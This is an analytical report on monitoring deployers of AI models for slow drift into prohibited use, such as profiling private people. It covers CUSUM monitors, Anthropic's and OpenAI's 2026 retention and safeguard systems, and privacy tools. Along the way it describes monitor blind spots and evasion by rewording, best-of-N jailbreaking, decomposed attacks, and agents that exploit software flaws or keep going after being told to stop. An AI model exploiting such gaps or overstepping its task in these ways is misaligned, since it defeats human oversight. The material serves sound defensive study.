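A false alarm in most of these tests is a single harmless request or conversation that the monitor refuses, whereas in the earlier calculations it was a whole deployer wrongly flagged. Even a low rate can therefore produce many alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, TwinGate would refuse up to four of the contractor's 2,000 requests a day even if all of them were harmless. The clustering monitor's rate of 1.5% would produce about 29 false alarms a day if each request were a separate conversation. Every honest deployer of this size would thus cause false alarms daily, while the CUSUM threshold used earlier allows one every 5,000 days.

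The developer can get around this by tracking the rate of the monitor's flags as another signal. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of the contractor's requests that name a private person and 1.5% of the rest. Running on all 2,000 daily requests, it would raise about 37 flags a day in week 1 and about 74 in week 26. No single flag would prove anything, but a CUSUM would quickly detect a lasting rise of that size. The monitor would have to record flags without refusing the requests, or the contractor would lose dozens of legitimate answers a day.

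Adding up scores helps only if the scores rise as the use gets worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applied a CUSUM-style monitor to the harmfulness of each turn in a conversation. It caught 12.1% of successful attacks and raised alarms on 15.1% of clean conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several sequential monitors on two sets of harmful conversations and texts. All of them kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but the share of harm they caught depended heavily on whether the underlying classifier had been trained for that task.

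A general harmfulness score would barely change during the contractor's drift. To detect drift, a developer should therefore accumulate signals tied to a specific ban, such as the share of requests that name a private person.

### How far do the results apply to drift?

The design lessons probably carry over to deployers better than the numbers do. In two separate tests, monitors did better with a small selection of revealing requests than with the latest requests (in one test) or the complete log (in the other). The selection helped because ordinary requests hide the revealing ones, and that applies at least as strongly to a deployer whose business is mostly legitimate.

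The detection rates are harder to apply to gradual drift. Most of the tests used tasks that are plainly forbidden when seen as a whole, such as breaking into a computer system, and the language model that makes the final decision is checking for a known kind of violation. The contractor's drift ends in paragraphs that any councillor's office might request, so a monitor could link all forty and still approve them. But people who drift are not rewording their requests to avoid notice, and such rewording reduced the monitors' detections by between a quarter and a half in Azarafrooz's test. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

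False-alarm rates are probably higher in real use than in these tests. Researchers built the harmless background by randomly mixing recorded agent tasks, public chat logs and collections of instructions, so the simulated customers never launch a product, win a client or enter a busy season. Azarafrooz's hard cases are a partial exception, and they produced by far the highest false-alarm rates.

Little of the evidence from real customers includes error rates. Sumers and colleagues used their summaries of summaries on real computer-use traffic and compared the system's judgements about whole patterns of use with those of human reviewers. They calculated how many of its alarms were right and how many harmful patterns it caught, and used the results to improve the system's instructions, but their post doesn't include the figures. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they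 found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces, which is very different from a gradual shift into surveillance over six months.

The tests also use short user histories. The longest has 400 prompts, which the contractor sends in a fifth of a day. TwinGate can store about 6 million earlier requests on a single graphics card. Sun, Li and colleagues tested its memory at 1,000 requests a second, and at that rate it holds only the last 100 minutes. The same memory could hold all 260,000 of the contractor's requests, so it would not run short if the developer followed each deployer separately instead of monitoring everyone at once.

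No published test appears to follow an organisation's unplanned drift for months. Voroshilov's simulation had unplanned drift, but it covered one working day and measured what the agent did without testing a monitor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months, but it looked for changes the companies had made to the models rather than changes in how deployers used them. A study of deployers would share two of its problems. The researchers had no record of the true changes, so they wrote to some of the companies to ask. Their alarm also compared each result with the average of the previous 100, about four days' worth, and this moving baseline could miss slow changes.

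### A test that would measure drift

A better test could begin as a larger version of Voroshilov's simulation. Researchers would simulate 240 fictional organisations for 26 weeks, each with a declared purpose and staff played by AI models or volunteers. The staff would face ordinary pressures, such as demanding clients, targets and colleagues who leave halfway through a project, but nobody would tell them to break a rule. Some organisations would drift towards a prohibited purpose, some would change their work legitimately and others would hardly change. Including all of them in the results would avoid the selection bias of studies that start from a disaster and work backwards.

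The simulation would only have to generate the developer's daily sample of 200 requests, which would come to 26,000 per organisation and about 6 million for the whole test.

Reviewers would then read each organisation's full record, including what its staff did with the answers, and mark the week, if any, in which its use first breached the policy. They should not see the monitors' alarms. Reviewers would sometimes disagree, and the spread of the weeks they chose would show how precisely anyone can date such a breach. The monitors would receive only the data a developer has, and their thresholds would be fixed in advance. The monitors tested should include a per-request check, a CUSUM on simple counts with a frozen reference, a record of the most suspicious requests, and clustering within each account. If the simple counts did as well as the language models, developers could save a lot of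 money.

For each alarm, the main results would be how long before or after the breach it came and how much harm had accumulated by then, such as how many people had files kept on them. False alarms should be counted per deployer and reported separately for organisations that had changed legitimately.

Even a test of this size would leave wide margins of error. If 40 organisations drifted and a monitor caught 32 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 65% to 89%. If it raised false alarms about 10 of the other 200, its true false-alarm rate over six months could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. For a developer with 10,000 deployers, that would mean roughly 300 to 900 needless investigations. The test could rule out bad monitors, but it could not show that a good one is accurate enough to use on every deployer.

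Simulated staff may also drift more or less readily than real people, so the next step would be a trial with real deployers that volunteer. A developer could add a slowly growing share of simulated profile requests to copies of the deployers' records and measure how soon each monitor detected the change. This drift would be scripted, but the background would include real product launches and busy seasons. Auditors would also have to examine every participant at the start and after a year, whether or not a monitor had raised an alarm, to find any drift the monitors missed. Participants would have to let the developer keep their requests for that year and let strangers read some of them, and the deployers most willing to agree are probably not the ones most likely to drift.

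## What do AI companies monitor across requests today, and who sees the results?

In 2026, many of Anthropic's business customers found it hard to let the company keep their requests for even 30 days. Deployers on ordinary terms have less choice. According to OpenAI's API documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Customers need OpenAI's approval to keep their content out of the logs.

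A small contractor would probably be on terms like these, so a developer could already compare the contractor's requests over a month. The argument in 2026 was about customers with zero data retention, many of them in regulated industries.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers for its strongest models, at that time Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered those models. It did not affect customers who already accepted storage or anyone using weaker models.

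Anthropic explained that the models had abilities that could be used for both harmless and malicious work, and that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A check that keeps no record of earlier prompts can't count these attempts.

Most of what is public about the customers' objections comes from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers generally understood the reason for retention, but a firm that lets a new vendor store its data has to notify its own clients and update contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and they could accept a human reviewer only if the reviewer was their own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise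 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a Wells Fargo executive on the arrangement the bank wanted: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic chose which customers to quote while announcing a product that met their objections, so it may have left out other objections.

OpenAI acted first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI's post mentioned recent deployments that had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, but it did not name Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared the two companies' approaches.

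The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave the data on the customers' own infrastructure, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. OpenAI began rolling out its own system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public beta opened on 23 November.

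Anthropic also made a temporary concession that is hard to reconcile with its reasons for the June rule. From 1 September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic revised its help page to say that some organisations would be notified of this. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older safeguards for such customers screen requests one at a time. So for almost twelve weeks, these customers probably used some of Anthropic's strongest models without the monitoring that it had described in June as necessary. Anthropic may have judged that established companies posed little risk, but it also had a commercial reason, since OpenAI had just promised them zero data retention.

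### From a request to an alert

Under Anthropic's June rule, either Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider stores the text of the customer's requests and Claude's answers. Classifiers analyse many requests together, and if they flag a conversation for potential serious harm, one of a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can read it. Eligible customers can get a log showing when staff looked at their data, but Anthropic doesn't mention any routine alert in its description of the rule. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

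OpenAI's system is more selective about what it stores. As Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, and OpenAI's own post describes the result, a request goes through these steps:

1. A safety classifier refers the request for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. They stay there for 30 days, and the customer must not set up its storage to delete them sooner.
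3. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
4. Automated systems analyse related records together.
5. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to enforce its rules. A customer that disagrees can investigate in its own systems and choose to share the text with OpenAI as part of an appeal.

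OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models, after written notice. Its documentation describes two arrangements that can then apply. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the encrypted text on its own infrastructure and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires review. Under "Safety Retention", which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read content that classifiers have flagged as a potential violation.

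Anthropic's newer system stores the text in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems read a rolling window of traffic, and when they find a suspicious pattern they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case, looks up the relevant transcripts, and reports to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards.

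| | Anthropic, from June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who can hold the keys | The customer, if eligible | The customer | The customer |
| Whose staff can read flagged text | Anthropic's | The customer's | The customer's |
| What the developer learns | The flagged text | Category and severity | What the customer reports back |
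| What the deployer learns | No routine alert described | The full alert | The Safety Case |

The last column assumes that the customer has chosen every option. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a customer could use its own storage and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy of the alert. If it doesn't receive one, it knows only what the customer tells it.

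Both companies promise that software can analyse text their staff can't read. The software must have access to readable text at some point, and neither announcement explains what stops the operator from reading it then. OpenAI's documentation refers to a technical white paper on its system, and Anthropic published one on the security design of its June rule. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks such a system is feasible and the hard part is verifying it, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

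### How far back can the monitors look?

OpenAI's stored records expire after 30 days. Anthropic's announcement gives no length for its rolling window. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so the available history may vary by customer.

Thirty days is a short period for detecting the contractor's drift. In the last 30 days of the example, the share of requests about named private people rises from about 10.3% to 12%. If the developer sampled 200 requests a day and compared the first half of that period with the second, the difference would be about 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than the standard error. Classifying all 2,000 daily requests would make the rise detectable, but the rise would look like a minor change at a firm that had always written about individuals, because a monitor limited to the latest month, like a moving baseline,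 leaves out the earlier drift.

Such a monitor could still detect the week-26 profiles if its instructions covered profiling, but not that the contractor had started by summarising complaints about potholes.

The developer could solve this by saving the weekly shares, which contain no text. OpenAI's terms seem to allow this, because they exclude "customer content" from the logs of customers with zero data retention and list classifier outputs separately from content. But neither company mentions keeping long-term counts for each customer in its announcement.

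OpenAI's way of choosing records is another obstacle. Each of the contractor's requests looks acceptable alone, so a classifier would rarely refer one, and the monitor would depend on the random sample. Convective's summary doesn't give the sampling rate. If it were one request in 100, the system would store 20 of the contractor's requests a day. The CUSUM would then take 87 working days, about four months, to detect a jump from 2% to 4%, compared with nine days at 200 requests a day. An attacker who occasionally triggers the classifier would leave a much fuller record than an organisation that drifts without ever triggering it.

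### What misuse are the systems looking for?

The companies name these kinds of misuse:

- **Anthropic's June rule:** best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage, and extortion with stolen data.
- **Private Safety Processing:** people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop.
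- **Enterprise Frontier Safeguards:** attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, stolen or leaked credentials, and agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

OpenAI's example in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is a case of decomposition, in which the requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

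None of the lists includes slow change in a deployer's purpose, domestic surveillance, or covert political influence, although the bans on the last two depend heavily on purpose. The companies present these lists as examples, so their monitors may cover more. OpenAI keeps its ordinary abuse logs, which cover customers without special terms, to enforce its whole usage policy. Still, anyone designing a monitor from these lists would concentrate on hacking and weapons.

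Detecting stolen credentials comes closest to detecting drift. Anthropic notes that stolen credentials are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which requires some idea of what is normal for that customer. But a monitor for stolen credentials can use a moving baseline, and the contractor's profiles would gradually come to count as normal.

Coverage also depends on which model the customer uses. Anthropic applied the June rule to its strongest models because of their capabilities, and customers kept zero data retention on the others. Writing a paragraph about J. Marsh doesn't require a model that can break into computer systems, so a contractor with zero data retention could have produced all forty profiles on a cheaper model that the rule did not cover.

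### What happens when the deployer receives the alert?

Sending the alert to the deployer makes sense when the deployer is the victim. If someone has stolen its API key, its security team can check where the requests came from and revoke the key within minutes. If an agent has overstepped its task, the people who assigned the task know what they asked for and can stop the agent. In both cases, the deployer and the developer want the same outcome. The deployer's staff can also recognise a false alarm more easily than an outsider, because they know when a new product or client has changed their requests.

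Suppose the monitor flags the contractor's profiles in week 26. The Safety Case goes to the contractor's security team, if it has one. The team finds that an authorised employee sent the requests from the usual network for a paying client. It sees no intruder or runaway agent, so it would probably close the case and tell Anthropic that the work is legitimate, and it might well believe this. In a small firm, the person who opens the alert may also write the profiles.

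The alert might still do some good, because a heading such as "possible surveillance of private individuals" could make people there think of the work in those terms for the first time. A vaguer label, such as "unusual activity", would be easier to dismiss. This is one reason for developers to include the relevant rule in each alert, even if they leave out the text of the requests.

If a deployer has deliberately split up a forbidden task, the alert warns it that someone has noticed. Anthropic's system, as announced, informs the customer and possibly no one else, whereas banks must send suspicious activity reports to the authorities and may not tell the customer.

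Anthropic also can't easily check the customer's answer. The earlier calculation, which included honest changes in use, produced 698 alarms in 90 days, 18 of them about deployers that really were drifting. If every deployer reviewed its own alarm and reported legitimate work, 680 of the answers would be true, and without the text Anthropic would have little basis for picking out the other 18.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the Pentagon, since it could only ask how the military was using Claude.

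A contract could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring a second recipient outside the team that does the work, such as the compliance officers large banks already have. The contractor would probably have to name someone at its client, but its client is the city that asked for the notes.

### How much do a category and a severity tell OpenAI?

OpenAI gets its signal whatever the customer does about the alert, which is an advantage for detecting drift. Even if the contractor closed the case internally, OpenAI would still know that the monitor had flagged, for example, possible surveillance of medium severity.

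OpenAI could also count the alerts over time. A rise from two mild alerts about surveillance in spring to nine in summer might justify a question even if no single alert did. Because the signals contain no customer text, OpenAI could in principle keep them for longer than 30 days and compare a deployer with similar ones. Its preview doesn't mention doing this. The count would be useful only if the system had a category for surveillance and analyzed the contractor's requests.

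The signal gives OpenAI a category and a severity but not the requests behind them, so OpenAI can't tell a file on a protest organiser from a note for a councillor's meeting. It can check whether the classifier changed recently, compare similar customers and ask the deployer for an explanation. A fair process would also require a reviewer to read the requests before OpenAI limits access, but that is possible only if the deployer agrees to share them. A refusal is weak evidence of misuse, because a law firm, for example, may be unable to share privileged documents whether or not it has done anything wrong.

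"Safety Retention" offers a way around this, but only for severe risks, and a contractor's notes on local campaigners might not qualify. OpenAI must also notify the customer first, which could lead a deliberate abuser to stop or move the work to another developer's model. A contractor that saw nothing wrong with its work would have no reason to do either, so a reviewer could still learn something from its later requests. However, staff may read only content that classifiers have flagged, and the classifiers might never flag the contractor's requests.

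In August, Gogia described the disagreement as one about evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. His account fits the June rule well. But since September, Anthropic has offered to let customers hold the text and receive the alert directly, so it may now learn less than OpenAI. OpenAI's design seems better when the deployer's own purpose has changed, because at least one outsider finds out, though neither design gives an outsider enough information to settle the question.

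### What do the published cases show?

Much of the public evidence for monitoring across requests comes from the companies' own threat reports. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which an attacker targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A delegated task, such as listing the files on a server, could pass for routine administration. The credentials could connect the sessions, since a password stolen in one and used to log in during another shows that the two belong together. This is an inference from the description, and Anthropic's investigators may have found the link another way.

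The help page on Anthropic's June rule cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as patterns that the company's classifiers can detect only by analyzing many requests together. The page links to the company's reports on such campaigns but doesn't itself describe what the classifiers detected.

The Iranian operator who presented phishing work as web development also made a series of openly malicious requests, which Claude refused. A monitor that linked the operator's sessions could review the harmless-looking web pages alongside the refused requests. The fake job applicants in OpenAI's threat report would be harder to catch this way, because a cover letter and a practice interview look ordinary even together. Cover letters under several names from one account would be more revealing.

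All of these cases involve deliberate misuse, and several contain evidence that drift would not produce, such as stolen passwords or a string of refusals. Misuse can also be quick enough to fit inside a 30-day window. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, whereas the contractor's drift takes 26 weeks.

The reports include only operations that somebody caught and the company decided to publish, so they don't show how many the monitors missed or how many innocent accounts staff investigated. Conspicuous operators are probably overrepresented. The lack of published drift cases could mean that drift is rare, that the monitors don't check for it, or that companies settle such cases privately with customers they want to keep.

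The new systems could leave less information on the public record, because detailed threat reports depend on staff being able to read suspects' conversations. Under OpenAI's system, and under Anthropic's with fully automated review, staff can read them only if the customer shares the text. A bank whose key was stolen might gladly share it, but an organisation that found its own staff breaching the usage policy would have good reasons not to. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic's system does not use the stored conversations to train classifiers, so if such an organisation privately confirmed a case of drift, that case would not automatically help to detect the next one.

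## What does long-term monitoring cost in privacy, and what can reduce the cost?

The customers who negotiated with Anthropic over its 30-day rule, including the largest US banks, won a say in who stores and reads their data. The residents who write to the city about potholes have no such influence. They have no contract with the developer, and most of them probably don't know that a language model reads their complaints. J. Marsh is in the same position, even though monitoring for surveillance is partly meant to protect her.

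### Who bears the costs?

A complaint about a broken pavement may mention the writer's address, wheelchair and quarrel with a neighbour. If the developer stores a copy, its staff or anyone who breaks into its systems could read it. Looking for profiling adds another problem, because the developer can notice repeated notes on one person only by recognising that person across requests. A list of everyone deployers keep notes on would itself be a register of protest organisers, covering every city that uses the model. The developer could count repeats without storing names by replacing each name with a code calculated from the name and a secret key. But anyone with the key could calculate the code for "J. Marsh" and look her up.

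Deployers risk exposing their trade secrets and breaching professional duties, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Even the number of requests on a topic can reveal confidential information. If a firm that advises an airline suddenly sends ten times as many requests about insolvency, the airline might be in financial trouble, and investors would value knowing that.

The wider public loses privacy when someone uses monitoring records for a new purpose, which is the same function creep that drift monitoring is meant to detect in deployers. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, so a company can be forced to break a promise to delete data. In August 2026, the surveillance firm Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days after dozens of cases of abuse by police, according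 to The Next Web.

False alarms add to all of these privacy losses. If reviewers read 50 requests for each of the 698 alarms in the earlier calculation, they would read 34,900 requests, and 97% of those would come from deployers that had done nothing wrong.

### Does monitoring change what people ask?

People may avoid lawful activities because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about US government surveillance. Views fell by about 20%, and the longer-term trend also changed. Reading these articles is legal, so most of the lost readers had probably been doing nothing wrong.

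The study can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and news events also affect traffic to such articles. People may also react differently to an AI company that counts requests than to a spy agency. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, worries that people will stop asking AI models about domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work, but offers no data on whether they do.

Monitoring can't deter a resident who doesn't know about it. The contractor's staff would know, and some deterrence might be welcome, since an official who expects questions may hesitate to ask for another note on J. Marsh. But the same official might also stop using the model to answer her letters.

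### What does the GDPR require?

If the city were in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation would protect the residents and J. Marsh. A developer that only answers requests normally handles personal data on the deployer's behalf. If it also analyses the requests to enforce its own policy, it is probably using the data for its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis and must collect no more data than that purpose requires. The contractor's later requests contain a lot of data about political opinions, which is subject to stricter rules.

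The regulation allows organisations to keep data that identify people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose but sets no number of days, so a developer has to show what the storage achieves. Keeping text for thirty days may be defensible for catching attackers who send hundreds of versions of one prompt. For detecting slow drift, thirty days is too short, and storing the text is still intrusive. Keeping text for 26 weeks is hard to call necessary if a few counts would reveal the change.

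Weekly counts of the contractor's requests may fall outside the GDPR because they describe a company's traffic and don't identify anyone. The coded names would probably still be personal data for a developer that holds the key. The Next Web notes that European buyers find it awkward to approve storage by the provider under the GDPR, particularly for health and financial records.

### Do summaries protect the people in them?

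Combining data from many people doesn't guarantee privacy. In the earlier example, two salary totals, for groups of eleven and twelve, were enough to reveal the new hire's salary. Written summaries can leak private information more simply, by repeating what somebody wrote.

Mehta measured privacy leaks using 3,000 artificial conversations, planting made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in many of them. Software grouped the conversations into clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples. Each description quoted so little that only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, so any single writer was fairly safe. But of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had a description that exposed at least one.

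Two defences together reduced the leaks to zero. One was to publish only clusters of at least 25 conversations, and the other was to delete text that looked like an email address, a phone number or a similar identifier. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, which makes the result weaker evidence that the defences would work on other data. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, and acknowledges that such rules miss people whom a text describes without naming. For example, "the woman who chairs the tenants' group and organises the May march" contains no pattern to delete.

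*CLIOPATRA* tested a harder case, a local copy of Anthropic's Clio, which is supposed to leave private details out of its summaries. The researchers mixed 100 artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. An attacker who could influence the data knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease from the cluster descriptions. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker's best method was right for 39 of the 100 targets, while guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22. A more cautious version answered for only 17 targets and was right every time. In a separate test, the attacker recovered an API key from 56 of 100 artificial programming requests, so deployers' secrets can leak too.

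Larger datasets gave more protection. With five known symptoms, the cautious attacker got answers for 26 targets among 1,000 other conversations, but for only 2 among 100,000. Clio's final step, in which a model rates each description for privacy, didn't help. Across four model families, this step flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease and gave more than half of them the best possible rating.

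The most effective defence was Urania, which adds random noise under a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. With Claude models, it reduced the attacker's accuracy on confident answers from 100% to 48%. But Urania's summaries cover fewer topics, which makes them less useful.

Anthropic has since opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers. In August 2026 it reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* argues that this audit did not consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who tampers with the data. The two results are compatible because the testers examined the real system under Anthropic's assumptions about attackers, while *CLIOPATRA*'s attack assumed a stronger attacker and mostly used far less data.

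Summaries of a single deployer's requests carry a different risk because every conversation comes from one known firm. A description of a campaigner that would fit thousands of people across all of Claude's users might fit only one person in the contractor's city. Anthropic also drops its minimum cluster sizes for safety investigations, though fewer people would read these summaries than a public report.

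### What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy limits how much one entry in the data can affect what an observer sees. *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2018) explains that changing one entry can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A larger ε (epsilon) means weaker protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about any one entry. With ε = 1, it is 2.7. The test of Urania used ε = 25, which gives a factor of 72 billion. The noise hindered the attacker in that test, but the formal guarantee at ε = 25 is close to worthless.

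The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest difference one entry can make. One request can change the contractor's daily count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so the developer might record a true count of 4 as 5.8 or 2.1.

Publishing a running total is harder, because each request affects every later total. In *Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2010), Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum solved this by adding noise to blocks of data. For the contractor, the developer would count hits in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 requests and so on, up to 16,384, and add noise to each count once. The total after 13 requests is the sum of a block of 8, a block of 4 and a block of 1. Each request belongs to at most 15 blocks, and any total is the sum of at most 14.

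The table compares this with two simpler methods at ε = 1. The contractor's sample contains 26,000 requests over 26 weeks, and about 1,820 of them name a private person.

| Method | Typical error in the final total |
|---|---|
| New noise for every running total | 37,000 |
| Noise on each request, then adding up | 230 |
| Noise on blocks | 80 |

The first method is useless because it has to divide the protection among 26,000 totals. Blocks are best if the developer wants a total after every request. But a monitor that looks for changes over months doesn't need a new total every few minutes. If the developer counts only once a day, it can add noise to each of the 130 daily counts and sum them, for a typical error of only 16.

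### How much does noise delay an alarm?

Cummings and colleagues published the first differentially private methods for detecting a change. Their method for live data adds noise to both the evidence and the alarm threshold. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) applied the idea directly to CUSUM with less noise. In simulations, this version detected changes much sooner for the same privacy protection.

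Their noise depends on how much a single request can move the CUSUM total. With the earlier scores for a jump from 2% to 4%, replacing a miss with a hit changes the total by 0.714. If ε is at least twice that, or 1.43, the noise causes almost no extra delay when false alarms are rare. Below that level, the delay grows in inverse proportion to ε:

| ε | How much one request can change the odds of an alarm on a given day | Delay at 200 requests a day |
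|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 9 days |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 25 days |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 124 days |

At ε = 0.1, the alarm takes about 25 working weeks to go off, nearly as long as the contractor's whole drift. These delays come from the leading term of an upper limit that Xie and Zhang prove, so they are more useful for comparing levels of protection than for predicting an actual delay. They also assume a sudden jump of known size. Xie and Zhang leave open whether a better method could avoid some of the delay.

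The developer can make up for the noise by classifying more requests. If it classified all 2,000 daily requests, the delay at ε = 0.1 would fall to about two weeks. But software would then read ten times as many residents' complaints to give each resident stronger protection.

Aiming to detect a large change also requires more noise. With scores designed for a jump to 12%, one request could move the total by 1.9 instead of 0.714. Cummings and colleagues therefore advise designing the scores for the smallest change worth detecting. A developer that watches several signals could use the method in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026). It adds up the streams' CUSUM totals and compares the noisy sum with a threshold. The method assumes that the affected streams all change at once, which is more plausible for five signals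 from one contractor than for many unrelated deployers.

All of these methods require trusting the developer with the true data. Local privacy adds noise to each record before it leaves its source. The contractor's software might classify each request and report the true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives ε = 1. The developer would then see the share of hits rise from 27.8% to 28.7% instead of from 2% to 4%, and CUSUM would take about 65,000 requests, or 324 working days, to detect the change. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) proves a similar rule for a more general problem, in which the delay grows with the inverse square of the privacy parameter, so halving the parameter quadruples the delay. Local privacy also relies on the deployer to classify its own requests honestly.

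### Protecting a person and protecting the deployer

The guarantee in the table covers a single request. If 20 of the classified requests are about J. Marsh, setting ε = 1 for each gives her a combined ε of 20, which is almost no protection. Giving her ε = 1 overall would require ε = 0.05 for each request, and the delay would be about 248 working days, or nearly a year. The developer could instead count each person only once, but it would again need the list of coded names to recognise her. Urania has the same limitation, since it protects one conversation rather than everything a user wrote.

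Using differential privacy to protect the deployer would defeat the purpose of monitoring. Suppose the guarantee treated all of the contractor's requests as a single entry. At ε = 1, an alarm could be at most 2.7 times as likely when the contractor compiles profiles as when it summarises complaints about potholes. If the chance of a false alarm over six months were 2%, the chance of catching the drift would be at most 5.4%. Differential privacy can hide whether a particular resident wrote in, but a useful monitor has to reveal what the deployer does overall, so adding noise would not help a firm worried about its trade secrets.

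Xie and Zhang's method also protects only the timing of the alarm. The true CUSUM total stays in the developer's memory, where an intruder or a court could obtain it. Even without noise, an alarm after thousands of requests reveals very little about any one of them, so most of the privacy loss comes from the stored text and from what reviewers read after an alarm. Noise is more useful when the developer shares the counts outside the company, for example in a public report or a comparison for outside auditors.

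### Storing counts instead of text

A month of text can't show a 26-week change, but the developer could keep weekly shares or CUSUM totals for years. Here is what different records of the contractor's use would contain after 26 weeks, assuming five signals:

| Record | Size | Shows the 26-week rise? | Can answer a new question about the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days | About 43,000 requests | No | Only about the last month |
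| All text for 26 weeks | 260,000 requests | Yes | Yes |
| Five random requests a week | 130 requests | Roughly | Sometimes |
| Weekly shares | 130 numbers | Yes | No |
| CUSUM totals | 5 numbers | Only by raising an alarm | No |

The weekly shares seem to offer the best balance between privacy and usefulness. Unlike the CUSUM totals, they let the developer draw a graph, recalculate with different scores and show a reviewer how current use compares with week 1.

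But counts cover only what someone chose to count at the time. Suppose a newspaper reports in week 26 that the city has been sorting residents by the marches they attended. The developer would want to know when this began, but it never counted requests about attendance at marches, so it can only start counting now. It also can't run an improved classifier on requests it has deleted. And if the contractor appealed, saying that the classifier had mistaken street names for people's names, the developer couldn't use the counts to check.

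Keeping five random requests a week would fill part of this gap. About nine of the 130 requests kept over half a year would name a private person, mostly in the later months, so a reviewer could see the work shift from potholes to profiling people. The sample is only one request in 2,000, but the developer would still hold some residents' words for half a year and would have to justify that under the GDPR. The contractor could also keep the full text, while the developer kept only a digital fingerprint of each request to prove later that nobody had altered the text.

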